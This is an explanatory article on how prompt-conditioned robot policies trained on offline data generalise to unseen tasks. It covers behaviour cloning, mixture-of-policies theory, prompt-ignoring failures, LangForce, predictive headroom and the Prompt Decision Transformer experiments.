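# Generalising to unseen tasks from offline data with prompt-conditioned policies

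## Background: one policy, many tasks and a fixed dataset

A prompt-conditioned policy is a single trained network that controls a robot or other agent and receives, at run time, a prompt that indicates which task to perform. The prompt may be a demonstration, a record of interaction, a reward function, a written instruction or a video. Researchers train the policy on a fixed collection of recordings from many tasks. They want it to perform tasks that are not in the recordings when given a suitable prompt, without further training. The approach combines reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to collect reward, with an idea from language models, which can perform a new task from a few examples in their input.

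### States, actions, rewards and tasks

A common test problem, Cheetah-Vel, supplies the vocabulary. It is a simulated two-legged robot that has to run at a target speed. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give its specification. At each instant the *state* of the robot is a list of 17 numbers describing its posture and motion. An *action* is a list of six numbers that drive the joints. After every action the simulator returns a new state and a *reward*, which is one number:

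r = −|v − g| − 0.05‖a‖²

Here v is the robot's speed, g is the target speed and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the six action numbers. The first term penalises the wrong speed and the second penalises effort. Suppose the target is 2, the robot runs at 1.5, and the squares of its action numbers add up to 1. The reward is then −0.5 − 0.05 = −0.55. An episode lasts 200 steps, so a robot that kept this up would collect −110. The total reward over an episode is the *return*, and for this robot it can never be above zero. Many methods also discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1.

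A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards recorded during a run. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Such a problem is formally called a Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) of moving from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and the discount factor γ. A *task* is one such process. Changing the target speed from 2 to 3 makes a new task, even though it changes only the reward function. Making the body heavier also makes a new task, because it changes the dynamics T, though not the reward function.

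Families of this sort are called contextual Markov decision processes. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) describes their members as sharing states and actions, with a parameter c determining the rest. The literature uses the word "context" in two ways, which can confuse readers. In a contextual decision process it means the parameter itself, here the target speed, but many papers on robots and sequence models use it for the prompt, which may be only indirect evidence about that parameter.

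### Learning from a fixed dataset

In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, observes the result, adjusts its policy and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of trajectories and cannot collect more. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced those trajectories, such as a human operator, a hand-written script or a half-trained network. When there are many tasks, each usually has its own dataset and behaviour policy.

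The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives four reasons to learn from a fixed dataset: exploration can be expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. Medicine is the clearest case, because nobody would let a partly trained policy treat patients, but records of past treatment already exist. Robots can often learn by trial and error, but Levine and colleagues argue for using existing data because it can be reused for new tasks. A cooking robot with recordings of an onion and meat soup, and of a carrot and cucumber soup, might be able to make an onion and carrot soup without new data.

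The simplest way to learn from recordings is *behaviour cloning*, which is supervised imitation. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the action the behaviour policy took in each recorded state. Cloning needs no rewards, but it copies faults along with skills, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it assumes an expert demonstrator. Other offline methods aim to do better than the recorded behaviour by estimating the return that would follow each action and shifting the learned policy towards the actions with the highest estimates.

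To improve on the recorded behaviour, an offline learner must estimate the returns of actions that nobody took, and it cannot test those estimates. Suppose that every recording at a target speed of 3 shows a short, quick stride, and that the learner wrongly assigns a high return to a long, bounding one. An online learner would try the long stride, tip over and lower its estimate. An offline learner cannot make this correction, and because it selects actions with the highest estimated returns, it tends to pick those it has overestimated. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use.

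Cloning has this problem too. A small slip takes the robot into a posture slightly unlike any in the recordings, where another slip is more likely. Levine and colleagues quote a bound for the case where every recorded action is optimal. If the policy errs with probability ε on states from the dataset and an episode lasts H steps, the best guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner could visit new states and be given the right action there, the guarantee would grow only as Hε. With H = 200 and ε = 0.001, these terms come to 40 and 0.2 mistakes. The bound describes the worst case, and real robots often recover from small slips, but it explains why a low error on recorded data can be poor evidence of good control.

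### Adding a prompt

A single policy for several tasks needs more input than the state. When the robot is moving at speed 2, it should brake if the target is 1 and accelerate if the target is 3, though its posture and motion are identical in both cases. If both targets are equally likely, a policy that sees only the state loses an average of 1 per step on the speed term at any steady speed between 1 and 3. Biedenkapp gives a simpler example, in which the task and the action are each 0 or 1. The reward is 1 only when they differ, so no action is right for both tasks.

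A prompt-conditioned policy has the form π(a | s, prompt). According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025), such a policy is usually trained offline by behaviour cloning with the prompt as an extra input. Each training example pairs a state and a prompt with the action to reproduce, and training increases that action's log-probability. In the multi-task case, the prompt and the state come from the same task. At test time the weights stay fixed, and only the prompt changes from task to task. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) similarly models a generalist robot policy as a map from a state and a context to a distribution over actions.

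Prompts come in several forms, and the running robot could take any of them:

- A trajectory prompt is a few short recorded segments of states, actions and rewards or returns from the task, such as several steps of a run at the right speed.
- A task vector, written z, is a short list of numbers that a second network, the encoder, computes from recorded transitions.
- The agent's own history is a growing record of what it has tried in the task and what reward followed; improving by reading it is called in-context reinforcement learning.
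- A reward function can itself be the prompt, for instance as a sample of states with the reward for each.
- A written instruction names the task in words, as it does for a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor actions.
- A video shows a person or another robot doing the task, usually without any record of the motor commands.

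### Prompting or fine-tuning

The established alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which changes the policy's weights by training it further on data from the new task. The review *In-Context Learning for Robots*, by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the two by where they store information about the task. Fine-tuning stores it in the weights, where it remains until someone restores the old ones, while prompting stores it in the input, where a different prompt replaces it immediately. The term "one-shot" can describe either method, since a single demonstration can serve as a prompt or as training data.

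Prompting needs no training run for each task, and it cannot damage old skills by overwriting weights. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that where engineers must verify or audit a policy for safety before using it, they must do so again after every change of weights. However, fixed weights do not guarantee that the policy behaves well under every new prompt.

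Fine-tuning nonetheless remains normal practice in robotics. According to *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), even the best generalist policies typically need adapting to a given task before they perform well. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) reports that existing robot policies are largely unable to learn from context at deployment.

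In November 2026, *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods that were each given one demonstration of an unseen task for a simulated robot arm. On the LIBERO benchmark, three policies trained on other robot tasks to follow demonstration prompts succeeded in 23 to 27 per cent of attempts. Two VLAs fine-tuned on the same demonstration reached about 41 per cent. The best result, 62.7 per cent, also came from prompting, with the demonstration given to a frozen network that had been pretrained to predict values in tables of numbers, without any robot data. The systems also differ in many other ways, so the figures do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. They do suggest that the three robot-trained policies did poorly because of what they had learned in training, not because they relied on prompting.

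### Three meanings of "unseen"

A claim that a policy generalises to unseen tasks means little unless we know how much those tasks differ from the training tasks. We distinguish three cases.

A *within-range* task has parameters between those of the training tasks. Jeong and colleagues train their running robot on 20 target speeds from 1.1 to 3.0, in steps of 0.1, so a target of 1.75 would be within range. For a robot arm that learns to reach points inside a cube, reaching a new point inside the cube is a within-range task.

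An *out-of-range* task belongs to the same family, but its parameters lie outside the training range. The same study tests the runner at speeds of 0.1 to 0.5 and 3.6 to 4.0. It also trains an arm to reach goals in the inner part of a box and tests it on goals in the surrounding shell.

A *new-kind* task needs a skill, an object or a combination that no training task contained. For example, the runner might have to clear a hurdle, which no target speed can describe, or the arm that has only reached for points might have to open a drawer.

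*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes similar distinctions and shows that ranking them by difficulty is not straightforward. In its example, training varies friction while gravity stays at 1, or varies gravity while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses two familiar values in an unfamiliar combination. The survey suggests that such combinations are likely to be harder than interpolation but easier than extrapolation. A new-kind task that only recombines familiar parts may therefore be easier than an out-of-range one, whereas a task that needs a new skill is harder than either. The survey also states that there is no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate correctly to values not seen in training.

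Published results mix these cases. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization*, drew 40 target speeds between 0 and 3 and held out five, so their main running test measures within-range transfer. The "in-distribution" scores that Jeong and colleagues report come from the training speeds, so they don't measure performance on unseen tasks.

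### Four conditions for transfer

Transfer by prompting works only if the prompt identifies the task, the policy uses the prompt, the test prompt resembles the training prompts, and the policy can do what the task requires.

Identification can fail even with accurate data. Suppose the prompt is a single step in which the robot moved at speed 2 and received a reward of −0.5, excluding the penalty for effort. The target speed could be 1.5 or 2.5. A second step at speed 2.2 with a reward of −0.3 shows that it is 2.5. Without rewards, the same two steps would reveal the target only if the robot was already running at the right speed.

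Whether a policy uses its prompt is a separate matter, and Xu, Cai and colleagues devised a direct test. They started a simulated arm from identical scenes and changed only the demonstration, which showed one of three unseen goals: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a cabinet or putting it on a plate. The three robot-trained policies reached the requested goal in 0 to 4.4 per cent of 180 attempts each. In 5, 27 and 87 of those attempts they carried out a task from training instead. With demonstrations of training tasks, from the same starting scenes, they succeeded 86 to 90 per cent of the time. The unseen demonstrations did contain the necessary information, because the network pretrained on tables succeeded in 75.6 per cent of attempts with the same ones. So the robot-trained policies could select among tasks they knew, but an unfamiliar demonstration did not lead them to an unfamiliar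 goal. (One of the three also received a written instruction, which did not rescue it.)

Those failures may also be partly due to unfamiliar prompts, since a demonstration of a new task is a new kind of input. Prompts can also be unfamiliar because the policy that collected the test prompts differs from the one that collected the training prompts, which is called *context shift*. Moeini and colleagues report that methods trained with expert demonstrations as prompts often perform much worse when the test prompt records a less capable agent. An example is training the runner on prompts from a fluent sprinter and testing it on prompts from a stumbling one. The target speed may still be recoverable from the rewards, but the network has not been trained to recover it from a stumbling run.

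Even a clear, familiar prompt that the policy follows will not supply a missing skill. Huang and colleagues describe prompts as directing skills that a robot already has. In their example, a packing robot that can grasp every part may need only a demonstration to learn the packing order. By contrast, a running robot whose recordings stop at speed 3 may need a gait that appears nowhere in its data to reach speed 4. Jeong and colleagues compared five earlier task-vector methods on the running robot. Average returns were between −64 and −73 at the training speeds and between −188 and −230 at the out-of-range speeds. Their explanation is that a good encoder can correctly place a new speed outside the region of the training vectors, which gives the policy an input it was never trained on. The returns alone do not show whether the unfamiliar input or the lack of a suitable gait caused the drop,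 and an out-of-range task can easily involve both problems.

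## What training teaches the policy about its prompt

When Xu, Cai and colleagues gave robot-trained policies demonstrations of unseen goals, the policies often carried out a task from training instead. This is partly because the usual training objective scores a policy on how well it predicts the recorded actions. The policy therefore learns to use a prompt only as far as the prompt improves those predictions on the training tasks.

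### The policy that training converges to

In behaviour cloning with a prompt, each training example consists of a state s, a prompt p and a recorded action a, all from the same task τ. The network receives no label for τ, and its loss is −log π(a | s, p).

Consider one particular pair of state and prompt. Several tasks may produce this pair, so it may occur in training with different actions. Let P(a | s, p) be the share of these occurrences in which the action is a. The average loss on the pair is

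−Σₐ P(a | s, p) log π(a | s, p)

and it is lowest when π(a | s, p) equals P(a | s, p). The ideal network therefore reproduces the frequencies in the data. If the recorded action depends only on the task and the state, we can split those frequencies by task:

π*(a | s, p) = Σ_τ P(τ | s, p) β_τ(a | s)

Here β_τ is the behaviour policy of task τ, and P(τ | s, p) is the probability that the state s and prompt p came from τ. If training draws the prompt and state independently within each task, then by Bayes' rule this weight is proportional to P(τ) · P(p | τ) · P(s | τ). These factors are how common the task is in the data, how often it produces prompt p, and how often state s appears in its recordings.

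Training converges to a mixture of the training tasks' behaviour policies, weighted by how probable each task is. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, derive the same result for networks that predict sequences, assuming the network is flexible enough to represent the mixture and is trained to full convergence. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, prove a version for control that allows for limited data. Their error bound grows with the capacity of the model class and with the mismatch between the expert being imitated and the algorithm that collected the trajectories.

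### A robot with two goals

Suppose a point robot has only two training tasks, equally common. In one, the goal is on its left and the recorded steering action is −1; in the other, the goal is on its right and the action is +1. All recordings begin at the same place, so the robot can't tell the task from its starting state. It now receives a noisy prompt that is four times as likely to come from the right-hand task as from the left-hand one.

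The weights are 0.8 for right and 0.2 for left. A network that can output any distribution over actions will steer right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. A network that outputs a single action and trains on squared error will instead converge to the average:

0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

No recording contains this action, but its expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64, lower than the 0.2 × 2² = 0.8 for steering fully right (+1). *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the lowest achievable error into variation within each way of acting and variation between the different ways. In this example, the entire 0.64 is variation between left and right. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that in practice a finite network may settle on one of the two actions instead of their average.

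If an obstacle stands between the goals, the average action of 0.6 may drive the robot into it. On open ground the error may correct itself, because the robot's state is also evidence about the task. Suppose positions slightly to the right are nine times as common in the right-hand recordings as in the left-hand ones. Once the robot reaches one, the odds in favour of the right-hand goal rise from 4:1 to 36:1, and the average action becomes 35/37, or about 0.95.

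The same effect can override the prompt. If a bump pushes the robot left, to positions nine times as common in the left-hand recordings as in the right-hand ones, the odds of right to left become 4 to 9. The average action is then −5/13, or about −0.38, so the robot steers left even though its prompt still favours right.

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) removes this influence by drawing the training states independently of the task. P(s | τ) is then the same for every task and drops out of the weights. A robot that sampled each action separately could still switch between goals during an episode. To prevent this, the network in the paper's theoretical analysis also sees the episode's earlier states and actions. The paper proves that the network then behaves like posterior sampling, which picks one task at random according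 to its probability and follows that task's optimal policy for the whole episode. Our robot would go to the right-hand goal in four out of five episodes on average, and to the left-hand goal in the rest. The proof assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly.

Generative policies, which turn random noise into actions, can also learn left and right as separate actions, though not perfectly. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) shows that a smooth map from noise to actions cannot give substantial probability to many widely separated actions. The map must either change sharply somewhere or send some of the noise to actions between the recorded ones. For the point robot, a gradual map would produce an occasional 0.1 or 0.6 alongside the many −1s and +1s.

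### A goal straight ahead

Suppose the goal is straight ahead, so the correct action is 0. The robot's action depends on whether a prompt for this goal could have come from a training task.

If training prompts are noisy, a prompt for the middle goal may look like an unclear prompt for the left or right goal. If left and right are equally likely, the full mixture steers left half the time, right half the time and never straight ahead. The squared-error policy outputs 0, which is correct only because the data are symmetrical. With three times as many right-hand recordings as left-hand ones, it would output 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the same prompt.

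If no training task could have produced the prompt, the formula gives no answer, because every P(p | τ) is zero. Suppose that each prompt is a number c, which is always −1 or +1 in training, and that the middle goal has c = 0. At the starting state, the policy

action = c + k(1 − c²)

outputs −1 at c = −1 and +1 at c = +1, whatever the value of k. Its training loss is therefore zero for every k. At c = 0 it outputs k, which could be 0, 1 or −5. The middle goal is a within-range task, yet the training objective does not fix the action for it. The architecture and the training procedure decide which of these functions the network learns.

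Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) show in *Exactness at Inference* how much a network's architecture affects its output outside the training range. They trained small networks on f(x) = x² for x between −3 and 3 and tested them beyond that interval. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so they continue along their last straight segment. If that segment has the slope of the curve at x = 3, the output at x = 6 is about 27 instead of the correct 36. Sigmoid networks level off because their units have bounded outputs. The one they measured flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Continuing in a straight line is correct when the target is also piecewise linear, like |x|, provided the training data include the bend.

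Large networks with complex inputs often behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets with shifted inputs. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs tended to approach the constant prediction that minimises training loss. In the paper's analysis, unfamiliar inputs produce weaker internal signals, so the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output. There were exceptions, including adversarial inputs. If the point robot's network behaved this way under squared error, an unfamiliar prompt would lead to the average recorded action, which is 0 with balanced data and 0.5 with three times as many right-hand recordings.

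Neither study tested prompt-conditioned policies. Work on in-context learning comes closer and suggests another tendency, to apply the best-fitting rule from training. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model on examples of mathematical functions, then gave it examples of functions outside the training set. The model tended to apply whichever training function had a low error on the new examples. A point robot with this tendency would go fully left or fully right. The policies that performed a familiar task when given an unfamiliar demonstration fit this pattern, although their behaviour alone does not prove the mechanism. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) find that small transformers trained on few random processes identify the stored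 process that best explains a sequence, while those trained on many can learn a general rule.

Under the mixture account, a prompt can shift weight among stored behaviours but cannot add a new one. According to Genewein and colleagues, prompting reaches its limit with tasks that had no weight in training and require behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the mixture. Some new tasks are within this limit. For example, a network trained on coins of every bias can handle a bias of exactly 0.2 even if that value never came up in training.

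They also found a case where prompting fails even though training covered both biases in the new task, a fifty-fifty mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. A longer prompt tends to concentrate the network's probability on a single bias, so no prompt could make the network predict optimally for the mixture, but changing its weights could.

### When the prompt adds nothing

Even a clear and familiar prompt has no effect on the ideal policy when the state already predicts the action. This can happen because all tasks require the same action in that state, or because the state reveals the task.

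*Conditional mutual information* measures what the prompt adds. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the recorded action when someone who already knows the state also learns the prompt:

I(a; p | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, p)

H(a | s) is the lowest average log loss any predictor can reach from the state alone, and H(a | s, p) is the lowest from the state and prompt together. Ignoring the prompt therefore raises the lowest achievable training loss by the difference between them. If the policy also receives its history, both terms are conditioned on the history as well.

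The two-goal robot shows how small this increase can be. Suppose its prompts are perfectly clear and its episodes last 50 steps. At the first step, left and right are equally likely, so the prompt supplies one bit of information. From the second step on, the robot's position shows which way it is going, so the prompt adds nothing. Over the episode, the prompt supplies an average of 0.02 bits per action. A policy that ignored the prompt would have almost the lowest possible loss but would go to the wrong goal half the time.

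Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, apply this analysis to VLAs. They point out that a robot demonstration contains many different images and actions but only one instruction. The information that the instruction ℓ adds about the action, given the image v, can be no greater than the uncertainty about the instruction itself:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If the image nearly determines the instruction, a policy can ignore the instruction and still fit the training data almost as well. *APT* (2026) gives the example of a visible drawer, which makes it very likely that the instruction is to open or close it.

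A network can still learn to use its prompt under this bound. When the conditional mutual information is exactly zero, a policy that reads the prompt and one that ignores it can have the same training loss, so minimising the loss can produce either. When it is slightly above zero, the best policy uses the prompt, but learning to do so lowers the loss only slightly. Ignoring the prompt becomes harmful when test scenes are paired with different instructions from those in training.

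*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) defined this problem before VLAs existed, for networks that adapt to a task from a few examples. In one case, a network predicts how far an object in an image has turned from its standard position. With few training objects, the network can recognise each object and memorise its standard position, so it doesn't need the examples. It then fails on a new object, because only the examples show that object's standard position.

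"Meta-Learning without Memorization" defines complete memorisation as the case where the model's prediction has zero mutual information with the examples, given the input. One way to prevent this is to design tasks that no single prompt-free model can solve, for instance by randomly reassigning class labels in every task. Robot actions can't be shuffled this way, but recording several tasks in the same scene serves the same purpose.

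Changing the loss can also discourage a policy from ignoring its prompt. *JEDI* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a compressed form of a demonstration to predict the next key image of the robot's own episode. Most of that image is predictable from the current one, so the predictor could do well while ignoring the demonstration. The loss therefore includes a penalty unless substituting a demonstration of another task, or of the same task done in another way, makes the prediction worse. In tests that swapped the demonstrated goal, the resulting policy followed the new demonstration in 74.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 34.1 per cent for the same model trained only to predict actions. The robot model Zero-WAM also has a training objective that discourages ignoring the prompt.

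### Vision-only policies and LangForce

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained one VLA with instructions and another with images only. On two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, the vision-only model reached an action loss of 0.13 and the language-conditioned model 0.08. Both models were then tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training scenes. The vision-only model succeeded in almost no attempts, while the language-conditioned model had an average success rate of 55.2 per cent.

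Lian and colleagues describe the two losses as comparable, although 0.13 is more than 50% larger than 0.08. Both losses are squared errors from a generative action model, so their difference does not directly measure conditional mutual information. The comparison shows that a modest difference in training loss can accompany a very large difference in success. Both models faced the same unfamiliar images, so the instructions apparently helped the language-conditioned model a great deal, and the comparison is not evidence that it ignored them.

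Their results on the LIBERO benchmark show when instructions matter:

| LIBERO suite | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three suites, each scene is paired with a single task. In the Goal suite, the same scene can be paired with different tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, so the image alone doesn't identify the task. The standard model learned to follow instructions well when it was trained on data with this ambiguity.

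LangForce, their remedy, changes the training procedure without collecting new data. It adds 64 learnable tokens to the model's input, and the part of the model that produces actions can read only the outputs at these tokens. Each position in the input can use only what comes before it, so the order controls what the tokens can contain. Training uses two orders:

- Image, action tokens, instruction: the tokens see only the image, and the model learns which actions are usual in such a scene.
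- Image, instruction, action tokens: the tokens see both, and the model learns the action for this instruction. This is the order that the robot uses at run time.

A third part of the objective is a likelihood ratio, log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v). It is high when the instruction is easier to guess from the action and image together than from the image alone. For example, reaching for the stove is good evidence that the instruction mentioned the stove. The procedure blocks updates through the second term, so training cannot raise the ratio by making the model worse at guessing the instruction from the image alone.

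The implementation only approximates this idea, because it replaces the action with the action tokens from the image-only order. Those tokens depend only on the image, so they cannot contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the procedure helps than that it helps for the stated reason.

In SimplerEnv, success rose from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent. The added tokens alone raised it to 57.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from the two-order training and the likelihood ratio. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, success rose from 47.8 to 52.6 per cent. The vision-only model reached 44.6 per cent, which suggests that instructions made little difference to the standard model on this benchmark.

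Lian and colleagues also tested a real arm that had to pick up blocks of a named colour. With a single block of a colour absent from the robot demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, only slightly more than the best alternative, a VLA called π0.5, which succeeded in 7. The standard model succeeded in 2. In a test with four familiar vegetables, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts and the standard model in 71. All the real-robot tests were simple pick-and-place tasks. Lian and colleagues consider recording more ambiguous scenes the more fundamental solution, and present LangForce as a way to make better use of existing data.

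### Predictive headroom

A similar problem affects benchmarks in which the tasks differ in their dynamics. Researchers often vary a hidden parameter, such as a mass or a force, and check whether a model improves when it can infer that parameter from experience. A small improvement might mean that the model infers badly, or that there was little left to infer. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, October 2026) offers a way to tell these apart.

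They define *predictive headroom* as I(θ; s′ | s, a), where θ is the hidden parameter and s′ is the next state. It is the most that knowing θ could reduce the average log loss of a predictor that already has the current state and action. The quantity for ignored prompts has the same form, but with the next action in place of the next state.

They measured it in three simulated environments, using 5,000 episodes of random actions in each setting:

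- In Wind, a hidden wind pushes an agent across a small walled grid.
- In Resistance, each action fails with a hidden probability and leaves the agent where it was.
- In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point, whose position and velocity are visible.

For each environment they also calculated how much the hidden parameter would matter if the state gave no clue to it. They did this first at a fixed reference set of states and then at the states that the agent visited. The results are in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits:

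| Environment | Reference states, no clue from state | Visited states, no clue from state | Predictive headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Headroom is low in all three, but for different reasons. In Resistance, the hidden probability has little effect on the next state. In Wind, the effect is large in open space (0.871), but walls block some of the movement at the visited positions, which reduces it to 0.620. Position accounts for most of the remaining reduction, because every episode starts in the same corner and an agent that has drifted far along one axis has probably had wind in that direction. In Attractor, the point's position and velocity reveal which corner is pulling it.

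To test this explanation, Smirnov and colleagues reset the state during episodes without changing the hidden parameter. In Wind, giving the agent a random position and direction every 10 steps raised headroom from 0.078 to 0.411, and doing so every 2 steps raised it to 0.723. In Attractor, resetting the agent to a random position with zero velocity every 10 steps raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.473. Resetting only the position raised it to 0.143, because the velocity still carried evidence about the corner. The resets also changed which states the agent visited, so the increases do not come only from erasing evidence.

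These measurements cover one-step prediction under random actions, in simulators with known dynamics. A trained policy would visit other states, so headroom would need to be measured separately for it. Headroom also does not directly measure how much task inference helps control. A wind that barely changes the next position may still matter over a hundred steps, and an easily detected wind may not matter if the same action is best in every wind. Because headroom ignores rewards, it is uninformative about tasks that share their dynamics, such as running at different target speeds.

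A benchmark that varies a parameter does not necessarily test task inference. In Wind, perfect knowledge of the wind could improve one-step log loss by only 0.077 nats on average, so a small gain there would be weak evidence against an inference method. Widening the parameter range may not help, because stronger forces can also be easier to detect from the state. Smirnov and colleagues recommend that researchers report the largest possible gain, or headroom, together with how they collected the data and reset the episodes. A similar, practical check for a prompt-conditioned policy is to train and test a copy without the prompt. On LIBERO's Object suite, such a copy succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time, so a high score there is no evidence that a policy follows instructions.

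## Demonstration segments as prompts

The Prompt Decision Transformer, or Prompt-DT (Xu et al., 2022), is the best-known method that uses trajectory prompts, and many later papers use it as a baseline. It makes a small change to the Decision Transformer, an earlier method for single tasks.

### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer in 2021. It treats control as sequence prediction: a transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads the most recent steps of an episode and predicts the next action. Training is behaviour cloning with one extra input, the *return-to-go*, which is the total reward from the current step to the end of the episode:

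r̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

In the training data, the sum of future rewards is known at every step because each recorded episode has ended. The network can therefore learn which actions preceded high returns and which preceded low ones. At run time the future rewards are unknown, so the user chooses a target return for the whole episode, and the program subtracts each reward from it as it arrives. A high target should then produce the actions that accompanied high returns in the recordings, but only under certain conditions on the data and the environment.

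The robot from the first section runs at 1.5 when the target speed is 2 and collects −0.55 per step for 200 steps, so its return-to-go is −110 at the first step and −109.45 at the second. At test time, Xu and colleagues set the target return for this family of tasks to 0, the best conceivable value. After one step with a reward of −0.55, the return-to-go becomes 0 − (−0.55) = 0.55, and after 100 such steps it is 55. Rewards are never positive, so no recording contains a positive return-to-go, and this input moves further from the training data as the episode goes on. Prompt-DT still does well on the task, probably because it depends little on the return-to-go there.

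### How Prompt-DT works

Each training task has its own dataset and a small set of demonstrations taken from it. To make a prompt, the program picks J demonstration episodes at random and cuts a segment of H consecutive steps from each. This gives a prompt of K* = JH steps, each consisting of a return-to-go, a state and an action. The main experiments used one segment per prompt, with five steps for the simulated running robots, 15 for an arm that presses number keys and two for an arm that reaches for points.

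The prompt contains rewards only implicitly, as differences between consecutive returns-to-go: rₜ = r̂ₜ − r̂ₜ₊₁. Even a two-step segment therefore provides one reward as well as two states and two actions.

The prompt goes before the K = 20 most recent steps of the current episode. Each return-to-go, state and action becomes one token, so a prompt of K* steps gives an input of 3(K* + K) tokens, or 75 when K* = 5. The network is small compared with language models, with three layers, one attention head per layer and 128 numbers per token.

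A training batch contains eight examples from every training task. Each example joins a prompt to a 20-step stretch of recording from the same task. The network predicts the action at every state token, using only that state and the tokens before it, and training minimises the mean squared error over all K* + K actions. Xu and colleagues include the prompt's own actions in the loss to encourage the network to extract task information from the prompt.

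At test time the procedure is:

1. Draw a prompt from the demonstrations of the new task, set the return-to-go to the target return and fill the 20-step history with zeros.
2. Feed the prompt, the history and the current state to the network, and carry out the action it predicts.
3. Subtract the resulting reward from the return-to-go and add the new step to the history.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the episode ends, with the same prompt and the same weights throughout.

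### The 2022 experiments

Xu and colleagues tested Prompt-DT on five families of simulated tasks:

| Family | What varies | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-dir | Running forwards or backwards | 2 | The same 2 |
| Cheetah-vel | Target speed | 35 | 5 |
| Ant-dir | Running direction of a legged robot | 45 | 5 |
| Dial | Number key to press | 6 | 4 |
| Meta-World reach-v2 | Point for an arm to reach | 15 | 5 |

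Cheetah-dir has no unseen tasks, so its scores measure only whether the policy can choose between two known ones. The test speeds and directions lie within the training range. Dial may be harder. Its training keys are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and its test keys are 6, 7, 9 and 0, which all lie outside the area enclosed by the training keys if the pad has a telephone layout.

There were four baselines, three of them made by removing parts of Prompt-DT:

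- MT-ORL has no prompt but keeps the returns-to-go.
- Prompt-MT-BC keeps the prompt but has no returns-to-go in its history.
- MT-BC-Finetune has neither, and adapts by updating its weights on data from the new task.
- MACAW is an earlier offline method that trains a network so that a few weight updates are enough to adapt it to a new task.

Prompt-DT beat MT-ORL, its prompt-free copy, by a large margin in all five families, which shows that these families require a prompt. Prompt-DT and Prompt-MT-BC performed about equally well in every family except Dial, where Prompt-DT's returns-to-go helped.

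In the main comparison, the two fine-tuning methods received only as much data from the new task as the prompt contained, which was five steps for the running robots. Neither did well with so little data. MACAW's best published results rely on fine-tuning batches of 256 steps. With five prompt steps, Prompt-DT and Prompt-MT-BC beat those results in Cheetah-vel and Ant-dir and roughly matched them in Cheetah-dir.

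The figures of 5 and 256 steps include only data from the new task. For the running robots, every method had also trained on 20,000 expert steps from each training task. With more data from the new task, fine-tuning matched or beat prompting. With batches of 1,280 steps and 100 updates, MT-BC-Finetune reached returns of 930 in Cheetah-dir, −32 in Cheetah-vel and 470 in Ant-dir, compared with 927, −38 and 367 for the five-step prompt. Prompting therefore needed far less data from the new task, but it performed clearly worse in Ant-dir.

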